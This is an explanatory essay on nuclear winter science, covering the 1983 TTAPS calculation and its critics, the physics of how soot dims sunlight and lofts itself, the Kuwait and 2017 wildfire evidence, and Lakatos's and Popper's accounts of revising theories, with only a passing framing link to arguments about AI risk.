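# Nuclear Winter, Climate Science and AI Risk: Firm Mechanisms and Revisable Estimates

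## What do nuclear winter and climate science claim, and which parts can change?

Nuclear winter is the severe cooling that could follow a nuclear war if smoke from burning cities rose high enough to block sunlight over much of the world. Crutzen and Birks drew attention to the smoke in 1982, and a year later Turco, Toon, Ackerman, Pollack and Sagan (TTAPS) calculated that the cold could last for months. Climate science is a much older and broader field, best known for the claim that carbon dioxide and other greenhouse gases from human activity warm the Earth's surface. Both subjects deal with harm to the whole planet, which nobody can test beforehand by experiment. Researchers in both have revised their estimates many times while keeping the basic physics. People who argue that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe face a similar difficulty, and they and their critics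 need a way to tell a reasonable change of estimate from an excuse.

### From weapons to lost crops

*Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) divides the nuclear winter process into stages, from the war to the spread of smoke around the globe. *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (National Academies, 2025), a review which the US Congress ordered, extends the sequence to ecosystems and society. Together they give a chain of eight links.

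A nuclear winter estimate starts with the number of weapons used, their power, the height at which they explode and their targets. Many earlier studies assumed tens of thousands of high-yield warheads, which no longer matches the world's stockpiles. The National Academies committee proposed four baselines for future work, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead.

The flash of heat from a nuclear explosion can ignite material kilometres away. The blast wave arrives later and can start new fires in damaged buildings, but it can also blow flames out. Where fuel is dense, the ground is flat and the wind is light, separate fires may merge into a firestorm, a mass fire with one strong central updraught that draws in wind from all sides. This inward wind limits how far the firestorm spreads, but nearly everything inside it burns.

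The third link is the amount of fuel that burns. Nobody has an inventory of the wood, plastic, cloth and asphalt in the world's cities, so several studies estimated it from population density. Several also assumed that each explosion would burn thirteen square kilometres. Scouras and colleagues note that this figure comes from Hiroshima.

Burning fuel makes smoke, which contains soot, paler organic particles and gases. Soot, or black carbon, is the dark part that absorbs light strongly. The proportions depend on the fuel and the fire. Very intense fires tend to produce less smoke, but with a higher share of soot. Researchers state the mass of soot in teragrams (Tg). One teragram is a million tonnes, or about two milligrams per square metre if spread evenly over the whole Earth. Modellers call the amount, composition and height of the smoke the source term, because climate calculations start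 from it.

Height matters because how long smoke lasts depends on which layer of the atmosphere it reaches. The troposphere, the lowest layer, reaches up to roughly 10 to 17 km and contains nearly all the weather, so rain washes smoke out of it within days or weeks. The stratosphere, above it, is dry, and its air grows warmer with height, which suppresses vertical mixing, so particles there can stay for years. The fire's hot updraught can carry smoke into the stratosphere, or the smoke can rise further afterwards because sunlight heats the soot and the soot heats the surrounding air.

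High soot then blocks sunlight. The measure of this is optical depth, usually written τ. If the direct beam from an overhead sun has strength I₀ above the smoke, its strength below is

I = I₀ e^(−τ)

Smoke with an optical depth of 1 lets through about 37% of the direct sunlight, and smoke with an optical depth of 3 lets through about 5%. Some scattered light also reaches the ground, so it is a little less dark there than these figures suggest. The first units of optical depth block most of the light. Going from 0 to 1 removes 63% of the original beam, while going from 3 to 4 removes only another 3%.

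Less sunlight cools the land quickly and the oceans slowly. The National Academies committee expected changes in rainfall within ten to fourteen days, and effects in the ocean that might last for decades after the smoke had gone. Crops then fail from cold, shorter growing seasons and lack of rain, and what happens to people depends on food stocks, trade and how governments behave. Researchers cannot estimate the effects of sudden cooling by reversing the results of a global warming study, because warming is gradual and leaves some time to adapt.

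### From emissions to damage

The climate chain is shorter, running from emissions to concentration, forcing, warming and damage. Burning coal, oil and gas and clearing forests release carbon dioxide. The oceans and land plants take up roughly half of it, and the rest raises the concentration in the air. Carbon dioxide lets most sunlight through but absorbs infrared radiation, the form in which the Earth loses heat, so less heat escapes to space as the concentration rises. The size of this imbalance, called radiative forcing, is about 4 watts per square metre for a doubling of carbon dioxide. The surface and lower atmosphere then warm until the planet again loses as much energy as it receives. Climate sensitivity is the eventual warming from one doubling. Warming causes damage through heat, rising seas and changed rainfall, and as with nuclear winter, the damage depends heavily on how people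 respond.

### What stands in for a test

Scientists cannot run an experiment to test whether burning a few hundred cities would make harvests fail. Hiroshima and Nagasaki are the only cities that nuclear weapons have destroyed, and it is unclear whether those two bombings had any global effect on the environment. Climate scientists can compare their forecasts with measured temperatures because the planet is already warming, but they cannot observe the same planet without the emissions.

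Researchers therefore study each process in the chain separately, using theory, simulation and observations of similar events, and then combine the results, as Scouras and colleagues describe. Some of the processes can be tested by ordinary experiment. For example, a laboratory can measure how strongly soot absorbs visible light or carbon dioxide absorbs infrared, and neither measurement requires a war or a century of emissions.

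Climate models combine physical mechanisms in one calculation. A one-dimensional model represents a single column of air. It can calculate how much sunlight passes through each layer and how warm each layer becomes, but it has no winds or coastlines, so it can't show mild ocean air reaching a freezing continent. A three-dimensional model, or general circulation model, divides the whole atmosphere into boxes and calculates how air, heat and moisture move between them. Most of the early nuclear winter studies were limited to one or two dimensions. The best current models couple the atmosphere to the oceans, land and sea ice, but this does little to improve their results if the soot estimate they use is wrong.

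Natural events give a partial check. The National Academies committee relied on wildfires, volcanic eruptions and famines, and called them imperfect stand-ins. Cities contain different fuel from forests, and volcanic haze is mostly sulphate, which reflects light, whereas soot absorbs it. In the abstract of a lecture, CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026), Brian Toon, who co-wrote the TTAPS paper, describes the asteroid impact 66 million years ago as physically similar but more extreme. It killed off about 75% of known species. That is decent evidence that a darkened sky can be lethal, but almost none about how dark the sky would be after a given war. Toon also says that nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, which researchers could do without a nuclear war.

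### How uncertainty builds up

Each link passes its errors on to the next. The National Academies committee concluded that however well researchers understand any one step, overall uncertainty always increases along the pathway. Some arithmetic shows why. The soot that reaches the stratosphere is, roughly, a product:

soot = area burned × fuel per unit area × share of fuel that burns × soot per unit of fuel × share that gets high enough

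Suppose researchers know each of these five quantities only to within a factor of two. If all five errors push the estimate in the same direction, it could be off by as much as a factor of 32. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the likely error is closer to a factor of five, which is still the difference between 5 Tg and 25 Tg.

The committee found the most uncertainty near the start of the chain, in fire and emissions, and at the end, in ecosystem services and the effects on society and the economy. It described the physics of radiation and climate, which falls between them, as relatively well understood.

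"Always increases" is probably a little too strong for every step. The committee itself noted that the loss of sunlight may level off once the smoke is thick enough. At any optical depth from 3 to 6, the direct beam is nearly gone, so uncertainty about soot hardly affects estimates of how dark the first weeks would be, though it still affects estimates of how long the darkness would last. For smaller wars, with thinner smoke, it would affect both.

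### Mechanisms and magnitude estimates

A mechanism is a claim about what causes what, such as that soot high in the air absorbs sunlight and cools the ground, or that carbon dioxide absorbs infrared radiation and so warms the surface. A magnitude estimate is a claim about how large, how long or how likely an effect is. One such estimate is that doubling carbon dioxide would eventually warm the planet by about 3 °C. Another, from Mills and colleagues as reported by Scouras and colleagues, is that a war between India and Pakistan would lower the average global surface temperature by about 1.1 °C in its first year.

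A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated the same India–Pakistan war scenario as Mills and colleagues, using the same climate model, and found no nuclear winter. The two groups disagreed about how high the smoke would rise, but neither doubted that soot absorbs light.

But the mechanism alone doesn't justify a warning, because the size of the cooling also matters. If soot from a war's fires rose, absorbed sunlight and cooled the ground by a tenth of a degree, every causal claim would be true, but there would be no winter. The term "nuclear winter" can obscure this. Scouras and colleagues say it properly means a large drop in temperature, but for brevity they also use it for modest drops. The claim that "nuclear winter" has survived forty years of research is therefore unclear unless it specifies which size of drop it means.

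### Lakatos and Popper on changing a theory

Philosophers of science have terms for distinguishing claims that are kept from those that can be revised. Much of this vocabulary comes from a 1970 essay by Imre Lakatos, a Hungarian-born philosopher at the London School of Economics, in Lakatos and Musgrave's *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge*. Lakatos held that one should judge a whole series of theories, which he called a research programme, rather than a single theory. Every programme has a hard core of claims its supporters will not give up and a protective belt of further assumptions they may change. The hard core of Newton's programme was the three laws of motion and the law of gravitation. Its protective belt included assumptions about the number of planets, their masses and the reliability of telescopes.

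The reason for the split is logical. Newton's laws alone do not tell an astronomer where to look for a planet; the prediction also needs the belt. If the core H and the belt A together imply an observation O, and O turns out false, then at least one of H and A is false, but logic alone does not determine which to drop. Lakatos observed that scientists blame A, and he thought they were often right to do so.

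That alone would excuse any amount of stubbornness, so Lakatos added a condition. A change is progressive if the new version predicts something new and unexpected and at least some such predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new version predicts nothing new or its new predictions keep failing. When Uranus strayed from its calculated path, astronomers kept Newton's laws and proposed an unknown planet, and in 1846 they found Neptune where they had calculated it would be. Lakatos's example of degeneration was Marxism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos*, the theory implied that the first socialist revolution would come in the most industrialised country. It came in Russia, and Marxists explained this afterwards with additions that, in Lakatos's view, led to no successful new prediction.

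Judging a research programme can take a long time. Mercury's orbit also departed from Newton's predictions, and in that case astronomers found no extra planet to explain it. By Lakatos's count, they accepted the anomaly eighty-five years before they treated it as a refutation, which they did only after Einstein had offered a better theory. Lakatos did not blame them for waiting. He also allowed that a degenerating programme may recover, so his test is much easier to apply to past disputes than to current ones.

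Karl Popper, whose work Lakatos was revising, was stricter. For Popper, a theory is scientific only if some possible observation would refute it. Popper (1962), in *Conjectures and Refutations*, describes an ad hoc change as an assumption added, or a reinterpretation made, so that a theory escapes refutation. Such a rescue is always possible, he wrote, but only by "destroying, or at least lowering, its scientific status". In the chapter *Falsifiability* of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, he allowed an added assumption only if it made the theory easier to refute. His example of one that failed this test was Fitzgerald and Lorentz's proposal that moving objects shrink, introduced to explain why Michelson and Morley had failed to detect the Earth's motion through space. Popper later conceded in a note that the proposal was testable after all, though less so than relativity. Since even Popper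 could misjudge a textbook case, a suspicion about why someone made a change is not enough to call it ad hoc.

There is good reason to doubt that the mechanisms are a hard core in Lakatos's sense, with the magnitude estimates as the protective belt. Lakatos's core is irrefutable because its supporters have decided to treat it that way, whereas soot's absorption of light is a measured fact, and a different measurement would have quickly refuted the idea. A claim may last for decades because it keeps passing tests or because its defenders shield it from them, and the two can look much the same from outside. The claim in this field that most resembles a hard core is the broader one that a nuclear war could cool the Earth enough to cause mass starvation. That claim depends on the mechanism, but also on the magnitude estimates staying large.

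## What did the 1983 nuclear winter paper calculate?

The work began with an article that the atmospheric chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks wrote in 1982 for an issue of *Ambio*, the journal of the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, on the aftermath of nuclear war. They assumed that a war would burn a million square kilometres of forest and estimated how much sunlight the smoke would block. They added that burning cities and oil stores might produce even more smoke. They did not calculate how cold the ground would become.

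The five TTAPS authors had the tools to do that, having between them modelled Martian dust storms, volcanic eruptions and asteroid impacts. Richard Turco had also studied nuclear weapons for years. Sagan's (1983) *Nuclear Winter*, an article for the Sunday magazine *Parade*, described how the group had checked its methods on volcanoes. The calculated cooling after a major eruption was generally a fraction of a degree, in good agreement with measurements. The group was already studying the dust that nuclear explosions would raise when it heard about Crutzen and Birks's work on smoke, and added smoke to the calculation. It published the result as *Nuclear winter* (Turco, Toon and colleagues, 1983) in *Science* on 23 December 1983. Turco had coined the term "nuclear winter", according to Physics Today's *Atmospheric calculations suggest a nuclear winter*.

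### The war and its fires

TTAPS ran several dozen war scenarios. The baseline was a war between the United States and the Soviet Union with 10,400 explosions and a total yield of 5,000 megatons (a megaton is the energy of a million tonnes of TNT). That was about a third of the two countries' arsenals, based on figures in Sagan (1983), *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, published in the policy journal *Foreign Affairs*. A fifth of the yield fell on cities and industry and the rest on military targets.

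TTAPS got the mass of smoke from a product like the one for soot in the previous section, but with the share of smoke left after the first rain as its last factor. Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter*, a 1985 review for *Physics Today*, set out the values:

| | Forests | City centres | Rest of the cities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area burned (km²) | 500,000 | 12,000 | 228,000 |
| Fuel burned (kg per m²) | 5 | 100 | 15 |
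| Share of fuel that becomes fine smoke | 3.2% | 2.3% | 4.5% |
| Share of smoke left after the first rain | 100% | 50% | 75% |
| Smoke (Tg) | 81 | 14 | 115 |

This comes to 210 Tg, and smouldering fires brought the total to about 225 Tg. The city centres, where TTAPS expected firestorms, contributed little because they made up only 5% of the urban area and TTAPS assumed that rain would wash out half of their smoke immediately. More than half of the smoke in the table came from the outer districts.

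The burned areas look too high. To burn 240,000 square kilometres of city, an attack would have to burn virtually every city of more than 100,000 people in the developed countries, with the bombs spaced evenly so that their fires didn't overlap. Levi and Rothman treated this as a very improbable upper limit and pointed out that as many as 60 warheads may have been aimed at Moscow alone. For forests, they cited a detailed study which found that an attack on targets outside cities would burn at most 70,000 square kilometres, compared with the 500,000 in TTAPS. When they combined their own ranges for all the factors, the total ranged from 4 to 318 Tg.

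In the baseline, explosions at ground level also raised 960 Tg of dust, but only a fraction was both fine enough and high enough to stay up for long.

### From smoke to cold

TTAPS started about 5% of the smoke in the stratosphere and the rest in the troposphere, with smoke from cities rising higher than smoke from forests. Scouras and colleagues summarise the paper as arguing that the smoke would be lofted into the stratosphere, but that description fits later studies better than the 1983 baseline. The altitude matters because smoke in the troposphere lasts only weeks, whereas the fine dust that fireballs carried into the stratosphere took about a year to fall in the model.

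To calculate the loss of light, TTAPS spread the smoke evenly over the Northern Hemisphere from the start. The hemisphere has an area of about 255 million million square metres, so 210 Tg of smoke comes to about 0.82 grams above each square metre. TTAPS assumed that each gram absorbs as much light as two square metres of perfectly black surface. The optical depth from absorption is then

τ = 0.82 g/m² × 2 m²/g ≈ 1.6

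The formula for a direct beam predicts that about 20% of sunlight gets through the smoke when the sun is overhead, but only about 4% when it is 30 degrees above the horizon, because the light then crosses twice as much smoke. The full calculation, which also included scattering and dust, gave average daylight of a few per cent of normal. Sagan compared this to the light under a dense overcast, and noted that many plants can barely make food as fast as they use it in such light.

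The last step was a one-dimensional model that balanced the sunlight absorbed at each height against the heat the air radiated away and the heat rising air carried upwards. In the baseline, the average inland temperature fell by 30 to 35 °C in about three weeks, to roughly −23 °C. It stayed below freezing for several months and was still below normal after a year.

TTAPS also modeled the smoke and the dust separately. Smoke caused the deepest cooling, and dust prolonged it. Without dust, temperatures recovered sooner. Dust alone cooled the land by no more than 7 °C, but the land was still several degrees below normal after 300 days.

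The eruption of Tambora in Indonesia in 1815 gives some support to the dust result. The calculated cooling from dust averages about 3 °C over the first year on a planet with no oceans, which Levi and Rothman judged consistent with about 1 °C for the real hemisphere. That is close to the cooling after Tambora, which led to the "year without a summer" in Europe and New England. Neither eruptions nor the nuclear tests of the 1950s and early 1960s provide a similar check on the smoke, which caused most of the calculated cooling. The tests totalled hundreds of megatons and had no detectable effect on the climate, but as Sagan explained, they took place over many years above deserts, tundra and coral atolls, and they set no fires.

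### The attack with 100 megatons

In one scenario, 1,000 warheads of 100 kilotons each exploded over cities, with a total explosive power only 2% of the baseline's. The land cooled about as sharply as in the baseline but warmed up again sooner because there was no dust. Sagan called this perhaps the most striking and unexpected result of the study.

Part of the reason is physical. City centres hold far more fuel per square metre than forests or suburbs, so they produce more smoke when they burn. The attack produced about 60% as much smoke as the baseline, but well over 60% as much darkening, because the first units of optical depth block most of the light.

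The other reason is that TTAPS changed the inputs. Levi and Rothman found that for this scenario the group had doubled both the fuel per square metre and the share of urban land that counted as city centre, and had more than doubled the share of fuel that became lasting smoke. Together these changes raised the smoke nearly tenfold. The attack produced 60 per cent of 225 Tg, or 135 Tg, but with the baseline's inputs it would have produced only about 14 Tg. Sagan put the threshold for severe effects at about 100 Tg of smoke, so whether this war crossed it depended on three inputs for which there was little data.

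Sagan disclosed part of this in a note under the table in *Foreign Affairs*. The note puts smoke at 3.3% of the burned material for this scenario, compared with 1.1% for city centres in the baseline. But the table also labels the scenario "nominal", a word Sagan used only for the most probable values, and the two figures cannot both be the most probable value for the same kind of fire.

Although the war's total explosive yield was small, Levi and Rothman estimated that it would burn an area equal to a tenth of the urban area of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people.

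### What a single column of air leaves out

The column had no ocean beside it, so TTAPS repeated the calculation with a water surface. Comparing the two results, the group estimated that the temperature drop would be about 30% smaller in the middle of a continent and 70% smaller near a coast. A drop of 35 °C would become about 25 °C inland and 10 °C on the coast. Sagan mentioned a similar 30% correction in *Foreign Affairs* but left it out of the rest of the article "to provide a small margin of safety". Engineers add such margins when they design a bridge, but in a prediction, leaving out the correction overstates the cooling.

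Wind carries smoke away from the war zone, which lessens the effects there and worsens them elsewhere, including in the Southern Hemisphere. It can also carry smoke into wetter regions, where rain removes it faster, which would reduce the effects everywhere.

Real smoke would also be patchy for the first week or two, and patchy smoke blocks less light on average than the same amount spread evenly. Suppose all of it sits over half of the hemisphere, with an optical depth of 3.2 there and clear sky over the other half. The average share of light from an overhead sun that gets through is then

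½ × e^(−3.2) + ½ × 1 ≈ 52%

compared with 20% for an even layer with an optical depth of 1.6. People under the thick half would be worse off than TTAPS calculated, and everyone else much better off.

The model used sunlight averaged over the year, so it had no seasons. A war in July, during the growing season, would cool the land more than the model's estimate, while a war in January would cool it less.

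Some omissions made the result too mild. TTAPS assumed that rain would remove smoke from the whole troposphere, but Sagan pointed out that the upper part may be very dry. Warm smoky air above cold ground also suppresses vertical mixing, so the smoke could last much longer than the model allowed, and sunlight could lift it higher. Overall, the column model probably made the cooling too severe and may have made it too short. Researchers later used three-dimensional models to estimate the size of both errors.

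Sagan reported that half a dozen other calculations had confirmed the findings. The early two- and three-dimensional models broadly agreed with TTAPS, but Levi and Rothman noted that the modellers had all started with about as much soot as TTAPS or more. Their agreement supports the conclusion that this much smoke would cause cooling, but has no bearing on whether a war would produce it.

The authors acknowledged much of this. The abstract of *Nuclear winter* describes the results as "necessarily imprecise", and in *Foreign Affairs* Sagan wrote that the calculations "are not, and cannot be, assured prognostications". He also asked for an accurate three-dimensional calculation, but added that there was general agreement on the overall conclusion of months of extreme cold.

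### What the public heard

By the end of 1983 the scientists had made three kinds of claim. The first was the mechanism, which hardly anyone disputed. The second was that land temperatures would fall to between −15 and −25 °C in many simulated wars of several thousand megatons. That range was only as reliable as the smoke estimates and the single-column model used to calculate it. The third kind, about policy and human survival, depended on those temperatures being about right and on much else.

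The public heard the conclusions before the paper was published. Sagan's *Parade* article came out on 30 October 1983, a conference in Washington opened the next day, and the paper appeared in *Science* almost eight weeks later. *Nuclear Winter*, a critical 1985 article in *Reason*, drew attention to this order. But almost 100 scientists had reviewed the findings at a closed meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in April 1983, so the work had faced some expert scrutiny before the publicity began.

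The main policy claim was that a nuclear war could cause a nuclear winter if it used more than a threshold number of warheads. Sagan put the threshold "very roughly around 500 to 2,000 warheads" and said that it applied only to the mix of weapons that existed at the time. By his count, a first strike on the other side's missiles, bombers and command posts would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads, so it would probably cross the threshold and destroy the attacker's own harvests even if the victim never fired back. Sagan concluded that the United States and the Soviet Union should cut their arsenals until no war could cross the threshold. This meant cutting their combined total of about 18,000 strategic warheads by roughly 90 to 97%.

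The evidence for a threshold was weak. The main sign that so few warheads could be enough to cross it was the 100-megaton scenario, with its nearly tenfold increase in smoke. Sagan also wrote that smoke would have only minor effects below the threshold and rapidly worsening ones above it, but the formula for how much light passes through smoke does not show that pattern. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon and TTAPS's own figure for absorption, the first 50 Tg of smoke would remove a little over half of the light, and the next 50 Tg would remove only another quarter of the original light. Sagan's threshold makes more sense as a judgement about how much cooling counts as a catastrophe than as a point where the climate changes abruptly.

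The claim about extinction came from biologists. Paul Ehrlich and nineteen co-authors, including Sagan, wrote a companion paper for *Science* that summarized the views of forty biologists who had met in April to assess the TTAPS results. According to its main passage, which Sagan quoted in *Foreign Affairs*, almost any realistic war between the superpowers would be "likely" to cause extinctions at least as severe as those that ended the age of the dinosaurs. In that event, "the possibility of the extinction of Homo sapiens cannot be excluded".

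The biologists' statement that human extinction cannot be excluded is cautious, but it rests on their much stronger claim that a mass extinction was likely. They had no experiments on how ecosystems respond to cold, darkness, radiation and poisonous smoke all at once, as Sagan acknowledged. TTAPS itself did not go as far as predicting extinction. In its abstract, Turco and colleagues wrote of "a serious threat to human survivors and to other species". The summary in NASA's catalogue of technical reports goes further than that abstract, stating that many species, "including humans, may not survive the war". It also states that 100 megatons would be enough for months of frost in summer, without mentioning the special inputs behind that result.

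Sagan argued that extinction should be taken seriously even if it was unlikely. He assumed that the population would stay the same, that people would live for about 100 years and that the species would last another ten million, which meant some 500 trillion people were still to come. By this reasoning, extinction would be about a million times worse than a war that killed hundreds of millions. Sagan wrote that it is wise to contemplate the worst "especially when its probability is not extremely small". He did not estimate that probability, and the TTAPS calculation could not have supplied it.

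## Why does smoke in sunlight cool the ground and lift itself higher?

The 1983 TTAPS calculation included sunlight warming the smoke, but not the warmed smoke rising out of reach of the rain. This is one of the omissions that could have made its result too mild. The physics of this lifting is simple enough to work through by hand, and satellites have recorded it in smoke from large wildfires since 2017. But smoke from the 1991 Kuwaiti oil fires stayed low, though several scientists had expected it to rise.

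### Why the ground cools

On a clear day, most sunlight passes through the air and warms the ground, which loses heat by giving off infrared radiation. When soot is overhead, part of the sunlight heats the smoke layer instead. *Atmospheric Perturbations of Large-Scale Nuclear War* (Malone, 1985), a talk to a medical symposium, explains that the ground keeps giving off heat and the smoke traps little of it, so the ground loses more heat than it receives and cools.

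Soot absorbs sunlight much better than infrared because its particles are so small. They are a few tenths of a micrometre across, which is close to the wavelength of visible light. The ground emits infrared at a wavelength of around ten micrometres, and particles much smaller than that absorb it weakly. A greenhouse gas, by contrast, lets sunlight in and hinders outgoing infrared.

The planet as a whole may absorb more sunlight than before, because black smoke reflects less than the clouds and land beneath it. The ground still cools because the smoke absorbs sunlight high in the atmosphere. Heat from sunlit ground has to escape through the water vapour and carbon dioxide above it, which keeps the surface warm. Soot ten or twenty kilometres up is already above most of those gases, so the heat it absorbs escapes more easily. Soot near the ground instead warms the air that people live in.

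### How much light the soot removes

A simple illustration shows how the dimming depends on the amount of soot. Suppose the soot is spread evenly over the whole Earth, which has an area of 510 million million square metres, and each gram absorbs as much light as 7 square metres of perfectly black surface. (TTAPS used 2 square metres per gram, but that was for smoke, which is only partly soot.) For 5 Tg of soot, the optical depth is

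τ = (5 × 10¹² g ÷ 5.1 × 10¹⁴ m²) × 7 m²/g ≈ 0.07

and the beam from an overhead sun loses 1 − e^(−0.07), or about 7%. The same sum for larger amounts gives:

| Soot (Tg) | Optical depth | Share of overhead beam lost | Further loss from another 5 Tg |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.07 | 7% | 6% |
| 25 | 0.34 | 29% | 5% |
| 50 | 0.69 | 50% | 3% |
| 100 | 1.4 | 75% | 2% |
| 150 | 2.1 | 87% | 1% |

Thirty times as much soot removes only about thirteen times as much light, because each added gram can absorb only the light that the other soot has let through. The table leaves out scattering, patchiness and the angle of the sun. With the sun 30 degrees above the horizon, the losses rise to about 13% for 5 Tg and 98% for 150 Tg.

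Even when extra soot no longer makes the sky darker, it still makes the darkness last longer. If rain, winds and settling remove a fixed share of the remaining soot each month, each doubling of the starting amount adds the same length of time before the sky clears to a given level.

Aircraft measurements in the Persian Gulf support the dimming formula. Hobbs and Radke (1992), in *Airborne Studies of the Smoke from the Kuwait Oil Fires*, reported an optical depth of 2 to 3 about 100 km from the fires. At that depth, the formula predicts that 5% to 14% of the direct beam would get through. About 10% of the sun's radiation got through the thickest parts of the smoke. The smoke absorbed 75 to 80% and scattered the rest. Each gram absorbed as much light as 1.3 to 1.8 square metres of black surface, a little less than TTAPS had assumed for smoke from a war.

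The ground cooled as well. In Bahrain, about 400 km from Kuwait, May 1991 was about 4 °C colder than normal and the coldest May in 35 years. Hobbs and Radke accepted Sagan's description of parts of the Gulf as a small-scale imitation of nuclear winter. The cooling is good evidence that thick smoke cools the land beneath it, even from only a few kilometres up. However, the effect lasted only as long as the fires kept supplying smoke.

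### How sunlight lifts smoke

Soot passes the heat it absorbs to the air around it. How fast the air warms depends on how much air there is to heat:

heating rate = sunlight absorbed per square metre ÷ heat capacity of the air in the layer

A smoke layer 2 km thick that absorbs 100 watts per square metre, averaged over day and night, would warm by about 6 K per day at a height of 5 km (a kelvin, K, is the same size as a degree Celsius). At that height the layer contains about 1,500 kg of air above each square metre, and warming each kilogram by one degree takes about 1,000 joules. At 15 km the air is about a quarter as dense, so the same sunlight would warm the layer by about 22 K per day.

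Warm air is lighter than its surroundings and rises, but how far it rises depends on the air above. Air expands and cools as it climbs, by almost 10 °C per kilometre if it exchanges no heat. To compare air at different heights, meteorologists use potential temperature, the temperature that air would have if someone compressed it to a standard pressure near that at sea level without adding or removing heat. In symbols,

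θ = T × (1000 ÷ p)^0.286

where θ is potential temperature and T is actual temperature, both in kelvins, and p is pressure in hectopascals. Air at 5.5 km might have a temperature of −20 °C and a pressure of 500 hectopascals. Its potential temperature is then about 308 K, or 35 °C.

When air moves up or down without gaining heat, its potential temperature stays the same. In a stable atmosphere the potential temperature of the surroundings increases with height. Air that something pushes upward therefore finds itself colder and heavier than its new neighbours, and sinks back. But if sunlight keeps heating the smoky air, its own potential temperature keeps rising, and the air floats up to the level where the surroundings match it. The speed of ascent is how fast the smoke gains potential temperature, divided by how fast the potential temperature of the surroundings increases with height. This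 gives the formula that Ohneiser, Ansmann and colleagues (2023), in *Self-lofting of wildfire smoke in the troposphere and stratosphere*, used to simulate wildfire plumes:

ascent rate = heating rate × (θ ÷ T) ÷ (increase of θ per kilometre)

In the middle of the troposphere, θ ÷ T is about 1.2 and the potential temperature increases by about 5 K per kilometre. Smoke that warms by 5 K per day then rises by

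5 × 1.2 ÷ 5 = 1.2 km per day

At 15 km, θ ÷ T is about 1.8 but the gradient is about 18 K per kilometre, so the same heating produces a rise of

5 × 1.8 ÷ 18 = 0.5 km per day

The stratosphere resists rising air much more strongly than the troposphere does, but its thin air heats up faster, which can more than offset the resistance. A smoke layer that absorbs 100 watts per square metre would rise about 1.4 km per day at an altitude of 5 km and 2.2 km per day at 15 km.

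Ohneiser and colleagues found that, in the upper part of its climb, smoke rises most slowly at the tropopause, the boundary between the troposphere and the stratosphere. In their profile, the gradient increases from 3.5 K per kilometre at 7 km to 18 K per kilometre at 11 km, where the air is not yet thin enough to compensate. Rising smoke slows by more than half there and should pile up just below the boundary.

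The formula treats the smoke as a compact layer, which describes smoke in the lower atmosphere poorly. Sunlight heats the top of a layer more than the bottom, so the layer stretches. In one day of simulated ascent, a layer 2 km thick grew to 2.8 km in the troposphere but only to 2.2 km in the stratosphere. A stretched layer warms more slowly, and turbulence tears it apart more easily. To climb a few kilometres, wildfire smoke usually needs an optical depth (counting both scattered and absorbed light) above 2 in the troposphere but only 0.5 in the stratosphere. Bright cloud below helps the smoke rise by reflecting sunlight up through it. In one simulation, smoke climbed from 4 to 16 km in seven and a half days with cloud below it and in thirteen days without.

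### The prediction of 1985

Smoke above the rain can stay up for months or years, and longer if it starts higher. It comes down only by settling or when slow winds carry the air down, mostly near the poles.

In *Influence of solar heating and precipitation scavenging on the simulated lifetime*, Malone, Auer and colleagues (1985), including Toon, one of the TTAPS authors, worked out what this would mean after a war. In their three-dimensional model, winds carried the smoke and the model's own rainfall removed it. They released 170 Tg of smoke over North America, Europe and the western Soviet Union, and in one version all of it started between 2 and 5 km up. For comparison, they also released an imaginary substance that winds and rain affected in the same way but that absorbed no sunlight.

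The imaginary substance stayed in the air for about a week, like ordinary particles in the real troposphere. Rain removed a lot of the smoke in the first two weeks, but in the July simulations about a third was still in the air after 40 days and was disappearing only slowly. Malone reported that after three weeks, about ten times as much smoke as imaginary substance remained in July, and three times as much in January, when the northern sun is weak.

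Self-lofting was one way smoke got into the stratosphere. The smoke also heated the air around it to 50 to 80 °C above normal, which put very warm air on top of cool air and stopped the vertical mixing that makes rain. The tropopause, the lower boundary of the stratosphere, re-formed at about 5 km instead of its normal 10 to 12 km. Smoke could therefore end up in the stratosphere without rising.

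Unlike the dimming formula, this gives some support to the idea of a threshold. In the simulations, a small amount of smoke hardly changed the atmosphere, and rain soon removed it. A larger amount slowed its own removal, so a larger share remained, up to roughly the 170 Tg of the main simulations. But the share increased gradually, and nothing in Malone's account points to a particular number of warheads. Malone also called the model's treatment of how rain removes smoke "very simplified".

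### The Canadian and Australian fires

On 12 August 2017, wildfires in British Columbia created thunderstorms that carried smoke to about 12 km. Yu, Toon and colleagues (2019), in *Black carbon lofts wildfire smoke high into the stratosphere*, used satellite instruments to follow the smoke as it rose to 23 km within two months. Their climate model best reproduced this rise with 0.3 Tg of smoke, of which 2% was soot and the rest organic material. In the simulations, the same mass of smoke reached only 18 km with 1% soot, and 25 km with 5%. Without heating by soot, the simulated winds soon carried the smoke to the polar regions and out of the stratosphere, and too little reached lower latitudes to match the observations.

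Toon commented in the University of Colorado's *Analysis of wildfire smoke will help calibrate climate models* (2019) that researchers had predicted the rise in the 1980s but had never observed it before 2017. Lakatos asked that a research programme successfully predict new facts, and this one was observed more than thirty years after it was predicted. Toon had an interest in the result because he helped write both the prediction and the test. But Ohneiser's group, working separately with a simpler model, also found that a soot fraction of 1.5 to 2.5% could heat the smoke enough to explain its ascent. As a rough check, the formula gives a required heating of about 8 K per day for the smoke's climb from 12 to 16 km in its first five days.

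Yu and colleagues chose the soot share that made the simulated smoke rise to 23 km, so the match in height is weaker evidence for the model than a prediction made in advance would be. The result still provides some support, because needing 20% soot to reach that height would have counted against the model. It needed 2%, which agrees with measurements of smoke from California's Rim Fire in 2013. Atmospheric System Research's *Vapor condensation in pyrocumulus smoke raises organic aerosol* offers one reason why the share is so low. Organic vapours condense in the updraught of a fire cloud and can double the mass of the particles, which dilutes the soot.

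When the model included only transport by winds and mixing, its smoke lasted about 250 days, while the real smoke lasted about 150. To close the gap, Yu and colleagues added a chemical reaction in which ozone destroys the organic material in the smoke, and set its speed to fit the observed decline. Because they chose the speed to match the decline, the match by itself is not evidence that the reaction explains it. But chemists can measure such reactions in a laboratory, and the change also implies that soot should make up a growing share of the smoke as it ages, which instruments on an aircraft or balloon could check.

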